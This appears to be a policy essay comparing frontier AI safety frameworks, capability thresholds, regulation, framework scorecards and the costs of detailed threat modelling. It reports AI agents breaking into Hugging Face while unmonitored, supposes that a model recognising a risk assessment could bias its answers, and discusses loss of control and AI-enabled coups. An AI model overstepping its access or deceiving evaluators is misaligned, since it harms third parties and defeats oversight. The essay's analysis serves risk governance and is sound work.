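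Google's definition depends on scenarios that the company doesn't describe alongside the threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a model has reached it. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google's two levels therefore differ in the size of the harm, while Anthropic's differ mainly in the attacker's resources and the novelty of the weapon.

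The three stated baselines all lie in the past, which is sensible because comparing each new model only with the previous one can miss gradual increases in risk. If a company worried about a new model only when it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25% over the previous model, ten models in a row could each raise that chance by 10% without triggering the rule. The attacker's chance would end up 2.6 times as high.

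But a company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, because it can use a different baseline for the release decision. Google's reviewers may consider that another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's own release adds little risk. Anthropic allows the same argument. If the argument is a major factor in a decision, Anthropic's board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve, and Anthropic promises to say so when the total risk is significant.

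Working out the pathways has also narrowed the category. CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones, because a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document that the evaluation organisation METR wrote for companies to adapt, leaves out nuclear weapons for a similar reason and radiological ones because they would probably kill few people. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four kinds in 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

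### A trigger before anyone can measure the risk

Anthropic calls this design an if-then commitment. If a model passes a certain level of ability, then the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that nobody can yet measure the risk itself. A company can't measure how many epidemics its model would cause, but it can test whether the model answers questions that used to require a specialist, and decide in advance what to do if it does. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds, so that it would have a plan when they did. A commitment made that early is also harder to abandon under pressure than a decision made in the week before a launch.

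OpenAI also acts before it has proof, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It uses "High" for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open up new ones. In summer 2026 it applied this approach to Astra, which it thought might have reached Critical for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. A company that waited for a reliable estimate of the risk would probably have acted later.

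The weakness is that the company has to notice when the "if" has come true. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's account of comments by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has since required live monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% extra computing. It also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

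The "then" has also become less definite. Anthropic dropped its list of prespecified tests in October 2024. In February 2026 it stopped listing the controls it would need for future levels of ability, and separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the non-novel weapons in the table, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters on the model's conversations, access controls and defences against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that this promise holds whatever competitors do. Anthropic's stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

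Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the careless ones would set the pace. But reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping promises to pause.

Asking whether small teams become more likely to cause a catastrophe is better than working through a list of controls, because answering that question requires describing an attacker and a pathway. But if-then rules appealed mainly because outsiders could see in advance what would happen, and outsiders can't predict which arguments Anthropic will find strong.

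### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four "systemic" risks:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

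Companies must also look for risks beyond the four on the list. In METR's example, a company might start from broad concerns such as economic security, free expression and the concentration of power, then select risks that come from the model's advanced abilities and could harm society on a large scale. A company that did this seriously would almost certainly have to consider the power centralisation that worried Saeri's experts. OpenAI's framework, however, covers only the four listed risks.

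For each risk, a company must define tiers based on what the model can do. According to the passage of the code that METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company therefore has to consider the next level of danger before its model reaches it.

The top hacking tier in OpenAI's framework is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI described Astra in almost the same terms in September. If Astra belongs in that tier, OpenAI would have to add a higher one to follow the code. The framework has no tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers that subject too new, and thinks monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand.

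METR suggests a practical way to make a biological tier measurable. Its example tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody knows exactly which models can do this, but by August 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each taken precautions in case their model could. METR would presume that any model with biology test scores similar to those three has reached the tier, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right because the developer wants to release the model.

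The code goes further than the thresholds by requiring risk modelling, which means a company has to describe the pathways to harm. The company also has to write down the risks it selected, its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects to reach the higher tiers. It has to report on each model as well.

Companies give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks but publish only summaries, and only where necessary. In one of these summaries, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN, hacking and loss of control, but the sections on risk analysis and tiers don't include the estimates. An official with the full framework could check the reasoning behind them.

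### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The clause that METR quotes requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The clause doesn't require the company to describe the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, so any of the thresholds in the table above would presumably satisfy it.

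SB 53 does put numbers on the harm. OpenAI, which wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this law, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. (California's own definition also counts serious injuries.) Other documents set very different limits:

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
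|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions | No figure |

An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the first two limits but not the last two. OpenAI uses two definitions, one for the law and one for its policy. The word "catastrophic" can therefore refer to events that differ in size by a factor of 10,000 or more.

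New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can meet all these requirements without describing any pathway to harm.

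In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that nobody knows exactly what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, because a statement like "we may restrict access" is almost impossible to violate, unlike a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests.

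Some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own policy. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, which SaferAI researchers found less comprehensive than the company's main policy. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as meeting baseline legal requirements and reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. If regulators enforce only the legal documents, companies could weaken their more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

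Congress may add to the list of categories. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan released an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November 2026. It includes a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own more powerful successors. Adding a category at least makes companies consider the subject.

### How the frameworks scored

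SaferAI's December 2025 assessment is the most detailed comparison of what companies have promised. SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four equal groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Scores range from 0%, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if there was almost no room for improvement.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI based its own standard on the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and it borrows from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The low totals are therefore less informative than the specific gaps.

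Pathways were one of them. These were the scores for risk modelling:

| Company | Score | What its framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome |
| xAI | 31% | A biological or chemical weapons pathway in five steps |
| The other ten | 4–29% | No concrete scenarios or pathways |

In one of Meta's biological scenarios, which METR reproduces, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory work consistently. This scenario includes both an actor and a step. Meta says it also maps the causal pathways that could lead to each outcome, but it publishes the scenarios without the steps in those pathways.

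Although xAI was the only company to publish a pathway in steps, it came second. This may be because the score also covers other things, such as whether a company commits to using its models of risk and has outsiders check them. xAI also scored only 5% for its commitments to reduce risks, the lowest of the twelve companies.

The other gaps follow from the missing pathways. No company published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, or defined its acceptable risk as a combination of the two. None set a real numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. None showed convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the level it would tolerate. All twelve also scored 10% or less on looking for unknown kinds of risk, so the original list of categories largely determined what they looked for.

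The scores are based on companies' documents, so they don't reflect careful work that a company hasn't published or show whether it keeps its published promises. SaferAI's assessors give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is more recent and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and the other five got a D or lower. These grades aren't comparable with SaferAI's percentages, but the complaints are similar. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It praised Meta for adding detail on how it identifies and models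 threats.

SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so its scores don't reflect the 2026 version. The newer policy weakened the company's promise to act, but it requires more explanation. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out, for each threat model, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic can redact parts of the public version, though at least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is required only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research.

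### Duties that work without a pathway

Incident reporting works well with a bare category, because once someone has used a model in an attack, investigators can examine the actual attacker, method and victim. The category only has to be wide enough to include the event. Extra detail could exclude incidents that should be reported. For example, a law that required reports only of SaferAI's nine scenarios would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

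Whistleblower protection doesn't need to depend on a misuse pathway either. An engineer who believes that managers are hiding a bad test result deserves protection whether or not the engineer can explain how a terrorist would use the model. When this protection fails, the cause is usually something other than a missing pathway. For example, the Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

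An auditor who has only a category and a threshold to work with can check whether the company ran its tests on time and whether the right people signed the decision. Anthropic's yearly outside review, for example, covers procedure but not results. A review like this would show whether a company followed its own rules, but not whether those rules were adequate.

To decide whether safeguards are sufficient, a company has to specify whom they must stop. Suppose a filter blocks each attempt to get dangerous biological advice with 99% probability, independently of the others. An amateur who gives up after ten tries has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once, while a patient team that makes 500 tries has a 99% chance. The filter is fairly good against the amateur but nearly useless against the team, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

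The same problem arises with theft. Google recommends fairly modest security for a model that has reached its CBRN threshold, because the people it would help most probably lack the skill to steal it. METR's example requires more security at a similar biological threshold, enough to stop most malicious attackers. Google's reasoning holds if the thieves would make the weapon themselves, but METR's level is safer if a skilled gang could steal the model and sell or leak it to amateurs. A rule that only required companies to guard against "biological weapons" would give them no way to choose between the two levels.

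## What detailed threat models cost and what they miss

A company that has worked out who might steal its AI model, and what the thieves would do with it, still has to decide how much to publish. Defenders can use a full account of an attack to block it, but attackers can also use it as a guide. Detailed threat models also take up scarce expert time, go out of date quickly and can distract people from harms that nobody has described. Most of these drawbacks are reasons to be selective about detail rather than to leave it out entirely.

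### Instructions for an attacker

The danger of publishing a pathway depends on how much attackers already know. SaferAI published all eleven steps in its model of a ransom attack, which probably didn't help anyone carry one out, since the gangs know their own methods and MITRE's public catalogue describes many more. A biological pathway is riskier to publish because hardly anyone has carried out such an attack. A document that named a suitable agent, the hardest step and a way around it could save an attacker a lot of work.

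Building a test can create the same kind of hazard. Smith, Rose and colleagues discuss tests of specialised biological design tools in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. To find out whether a tool is dangerous, evaluators may have to use it for a task that a weapon-maker would also need to complete. The finished test then contains information on how to do that task.

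Smith and colleagues would start by reading the published research and consulting experts about many kinds of tool, which is safer and cheaper than testing the tools directly. Specialists would probe a group of tools directly only if it looked high-risk and the first step was inconclusive. Automated tests would come last, if still needed. This order also suits a field with many developers, where some of the best tools take little computing power to train and a regulator can't pick out the dangerous ones by size. But published research mostly describes what a tool did for its makers, so reviewers could miss a harmful use that nobody has tried. Where a direct test is necessary, evaluators can sometimes use harmless stand-ins, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial.

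### Redaction and restricted access

The usual answer to the secrecy problem is to publish the pathway without its dangerous details. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* bases 40% of a company's score for risk modelling on whether the company has models for every danger it has identified and publishes them in redacted form. Righetti's model of a bioterrorist epidemic estimates every factor in the danger without explaining how to make anything, which shows how much can remain after redaction.

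*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research on AI safety. Three of them restrict access in some way:

- Researchers publish the work with sensitive details removed and record why they removed them.
- They share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms.
- They announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

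*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out similar levels for outside evaluators. More information makes their results more accurate. For example, an evaluator who can read a model's standing instructions can tell whether it failed a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because its developer told it not to answer. But anyone with access could leak the information, so the paper suggests servers that cut off access after an agreed period.

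Outsiders have to take the hidden parts of a threat model on trust. Suppose a company publishes a five-step pathway, blacks out the fourth step and reports that attackers succeed at it 10% of the time. Outsiders can check how the company multiplied the probabilities, but not the 10% itself. If the true figure were 50%, the whole attack would be five times as likely to succeed as reported, and nothing in the public version would reveal the error. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company hid the step because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. *Epistemic Norms* allows material to be withheld because it is a trade secret as well as because it is hazardous, so the recorded reason matters.

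For decades, American nuclear security has made part of its threat model public and kept the rest secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to be able to defend against a specified attacking force, known as the design basis threat. The public regulation describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who may have a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are available only to vetted people who need them, such as plant security managers.

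In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the commission had revised this threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commission staff had changed some of their recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which readers could not have learned from the public regulation. The auditors thought these changes made the threat seem based on what companies considered feasible to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

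The example suggests that restricted access can work, but at least some of the people with access should be independent of the industry. Anthropic lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted risk reports, which is useful, but none of them is independent. The European AI Office, which receives companies' full frameworks, is more like the American auditors.

### Expert time

Detailed threat models also take a lot of expert work. To describe the effect of AI on a single kind of attack, SaferAI's nine human experts each had to supply 50 sets of four numbers in each of two rounds, or about 3,600 numbers in total.

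Few people are qualified to build detailed threat models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what is holding the field back. Participants said that specialists in fields such as cybersecurity are rare, and that those who also know enough about AI are rarer still. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suspect that the shortage is worse in biology, which has less in common with AI than hacking does. The shortage should ease as more specialists use AI in their own work.

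The cost of a careful model also rises faster than the number of factors in it, because the factors can be connected. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. The number of pairs that might be connected is:

pairs = factors × (factors − 1) ÷ 2

Five factors form 10 pairs that might depend on each other, and ten factors form 45. Most modellers save time by treating the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Several workshop participants doubted that finer detail was worth adding where data are poor, since it can make a guess look like a measurement.

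Simulated experts are much cheaper than human ones, but in SaferAI's comparison their estimates of total harm were sometimes less than a tenth as large. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it relies on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are. A model that recognises when someone is assessing AI risk might give biased answers that would be hard to detect. Officials may also be unwilling to base a rule on such estimates, even if they are accurate.

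Whether a detailed threat model is worth its cost depends mostly on how much money the decision involves. Suppose a model costs $200,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of moving a $10 million budget to defences that do 50% more good. The expected gain is equivalent to $500,000 of extra spending, which is more than the model costs. For a small firm that spends $20,000 on security, the same chance of the same improvement would be worth $1,000.

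A rough model can be enough even for a large decision. Two models might put the yearly damage from an attack at $10 million and $100 million, but both could show that better backups would prevent more of it than faster software fixes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a defender choosing between the two measures only needs to know which one prevents more damage. A regulator setting a limit on total harm can't ignore the tenfold gap, and should probably use a cautious upper estimate.

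### Models that go out of date

Murray, Quarks and colleagues expect that analysts will have to update their cyberattack models constantly and eventually replace them. They give the example of Cl0p, a criminal group that was known for both copying and locking its victims' files but now increasingly just copies them. In SaferAI's small-firm scenario, an attack succeeds only if the gang locks the files. The scenario therefore doesn't cover a gang that only copies them, although that gang may extort just as much money. A firm that relied on the old scenario might spend too much on backups.

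Analysts can update a threat model without starting again. For example, an analyst could adapt the ransom model to Cl0p by removing the locking step and asking experts again about the ransom, while keeping most of the rest. SaferAI's experts also gave estimates for several levels of AI ability, so an analyst can enter a new AI model's test scores without consulting them again, at least until AI solves every task in the tests. MITRE's catalogue makes the work easier because many cyberattack models can share its list of steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Workshop participants also feared that the field had too little money to keep up.

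It is also hard to know whether an updated model is any better. Researchers can't check a model of an AI-assisted pandemic against past events, as insurers do with flood models, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. They can still check some of its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift trials, so that the results can disprove them. Analysts can also vary each estimate in a model to see how much the total changes, which shows where errors matter most.

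### What a set of scenarios leaves out

A set of detailed scenarios covers only what its authors thought of and had time to model. Workshop participants therefore suggested reading many current models as lower bounds on risk. If a company's scenarios account for half of the possible harm, their total will be half the true figure even if every estimate is perfect. That total could still help the company compare defences, but it would be a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe. SaferAI's researchers wanted to estimate total risk, but say they had to give up some breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to estimate.

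Threat models that start from past crime are hard to apply to attacks that have never happened. Murray, Quarks and colleagues imagine unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is roughly zero. Multiplying zero by any amount of uplift gives zero, so an analyst has to guess the number of attackers with AI, with no history to go on. If nobody has imagined an attack, an analyst has nothing to estimate, and the researchers say such threats need a different kind of method.

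Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for unknown risks. For example, a company that would accept a 1% chance of some disaster might require the probabilities of its known scenarios to add up to no more than 0.5%. This is sensible, but the size of the margin is a guess, and having a margin doesn't help anyone find the unknown risks. A catalogue is more useful for that, because a team can at least use it to notice subjects that its scenarios leave out.

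### Harms without an attacker

Some risks in the longer catalogues may never get a good step-by-step account. Murray, Barrett and colleagues think their method should work for all four risks in the European code because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for bias or labour market disruption. For example, thousands of firms might each replace a few employees with AI for sensible business reasons. None of them is attacking anyone, and no single step decides whether the process continues. Workers' loss of bargaining power is also harder to measure than changes in their wages.

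Gradual loss of control has the same features. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a build-up of small, often rational decisions to hand tasks to AI. Humanity has no central authority to add up these decisions and no agreed goals to judge them against. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining important decisions every year, after ten years they would make only about 35% of the important decisions they started with (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), although no single year would have looked like a disaster.

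The causes can also form a loop. A firm that replaces staff with AI can cut its prices, so its rivals copy it. Fewer people then understand the work well enough to supervise the AI, which makes it harder to return to human staff and easier to replace the people who are left. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. An analyst can avoid the loop by giving every factor a separate box for each year, but ten factors over 20 years would make 200 boxes, and experts would have to supply numbers for all of them.

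Modelling a slow pathway also requires assumptions about what else will happen in the meantime. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An analyst who models a ransom attack lasting a few weeks can reasonably treat the rest of the world as fixed, but over 20 years there will be elections, new laws and possibly wars, and any of them could stop the process or speed it up.

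Even the harm is hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. The paper uses one measure, from 0 to 1, for how much influence people have at a given time, and another for how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. Separating the two is useful because people could have plenty of influence today and still be close to losing it permanently. But somebody has to judge which kinds of influence matter, and the paper leaves open how influence is divided among people.

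Concentration of power depends on how influence is distributed, which an average doesn't show. If five people in a group of ten have full influence and the other five have none, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had half. Some versions of this risk have a hostile actor and can be written as a threat model. For example, a leader might replace soldiers with AI systems that obey any order, then use them to stage a coup. But a company that becomes dominant by selling a better product may break no law, and people disagree about when its success becomes dangerous. A government that modelled only the coup would miss much of a category that Saeri's panel ranked fourth for severity.

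For these risks, researchers mostly propose watching for change rather than describing an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the points beyond which human influence is in serious danger, and measuring which remedies work. The paper suggests following trends over many years to detect a loss of influence before the worst effects. For example, a government might track the share of welfare decisions that no official reviews, and how often officials overrule the AI in the decisions they do review. It could decide in advance what level would make it intervene.

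*Who's in Charge* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, such as users who come away with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements that aren't authentically their own. Following a chatbot's advice doesn't count by itself, since the advice may be good. The paper connects these cases to the larger danger through competition. People who work with AI could displace those who work without it by being faster and cheaper, even if their work reflects human values less well. The larger danger is also more permanent and more deeply built into institutions, so a low rate of troubling conversations would be only mildly reassuring.

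Jackson and colleagues also mention computer simulations of many independent decision-makers. They have attackers and defenders in mind, but the simulations could also model firms that copy their rivals. All this work is at an early stage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists among its open questions which sequences of events would lead to loss of control, and how to measure disempowerment that people survive. Until researchers have better answers, companies or governments that act only on risks with a detailed pathway would ignore these risks.

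### Defences that need no pathway

Some defences work without anyone knowing how the harm began. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether it came from an attack, a laboratory accident or an infected animal. Fixing software flaws faster hinders both criminals and foreign governments. Incident reporting can reveal events that no scenario included.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this kind of resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable AI models to stay widely available, so they think society can't rely on making the models behave well or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They still want a broad mix of defences, including work on the models themselves.

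Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restrictions on AI models depend on a single chokepoint. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and a breakthrough that greatly cut the cost of training could make the restrictions useless. A country that had neglected its other defences would then be badly exposed.

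Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. Self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people who reported flaws and installing fixes faster. Nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

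The precedent is stronger for hacking than for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and recovery can't undo the deaths. That makes it more important to stop a biological attack early. Kapoor and Narayanan propose to do this with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in these controls.

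These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and they don't restrict AI companies. But they depend on assumptions about how an attacker would proceed. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes sense only because someone worked out that many attackers would have to buy DNA. These measures are therefore less general than disease surveillance, and a government that funded them would be relying on a threat model even if nobody had written it down.

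Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for the neglect of resilience. Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Their explanation is plausible, but a government that overcame these obstacles would still have to decide how to divide the money. Murray, Barrett and colleagues list helping with such decisions as one of the main uses for their risk models.

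Suppose the organisations in a city suffer 100 cyberattacks a year, each costing $1 million. The city can afford one of two programmes. Better recovery plans would cut the cost of every attack by 20%, and faster software repair would stop half of the attacks that exploit software flaws.

| Attacks that come through software flaws | Saved by recovery plans | Saved by faster repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | $20 million | $10 million |
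| 40 of 100 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 60 of 100 | $20 million | $30 million |

The city should choose faster repair only if more than 40 of the 100 attacks come through software flaws. To decide, it needs a fair idea of how attackers get in, but it doesn't need all eleven steps in SaferAI's model of a ransom attack or an estimate of how much AI contributes to each. If it has no idea, recovery plans are the safer choice because they save the same amount in every row.

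Health ministries face a similar choice when they prepare for epidemics. A vaccine stockpile works only against the diseases planners chose in advance, so it is a good purchase if they know which ones to expect. Good masks protect against almost any airborne disease, including ones planners haven't thought of.
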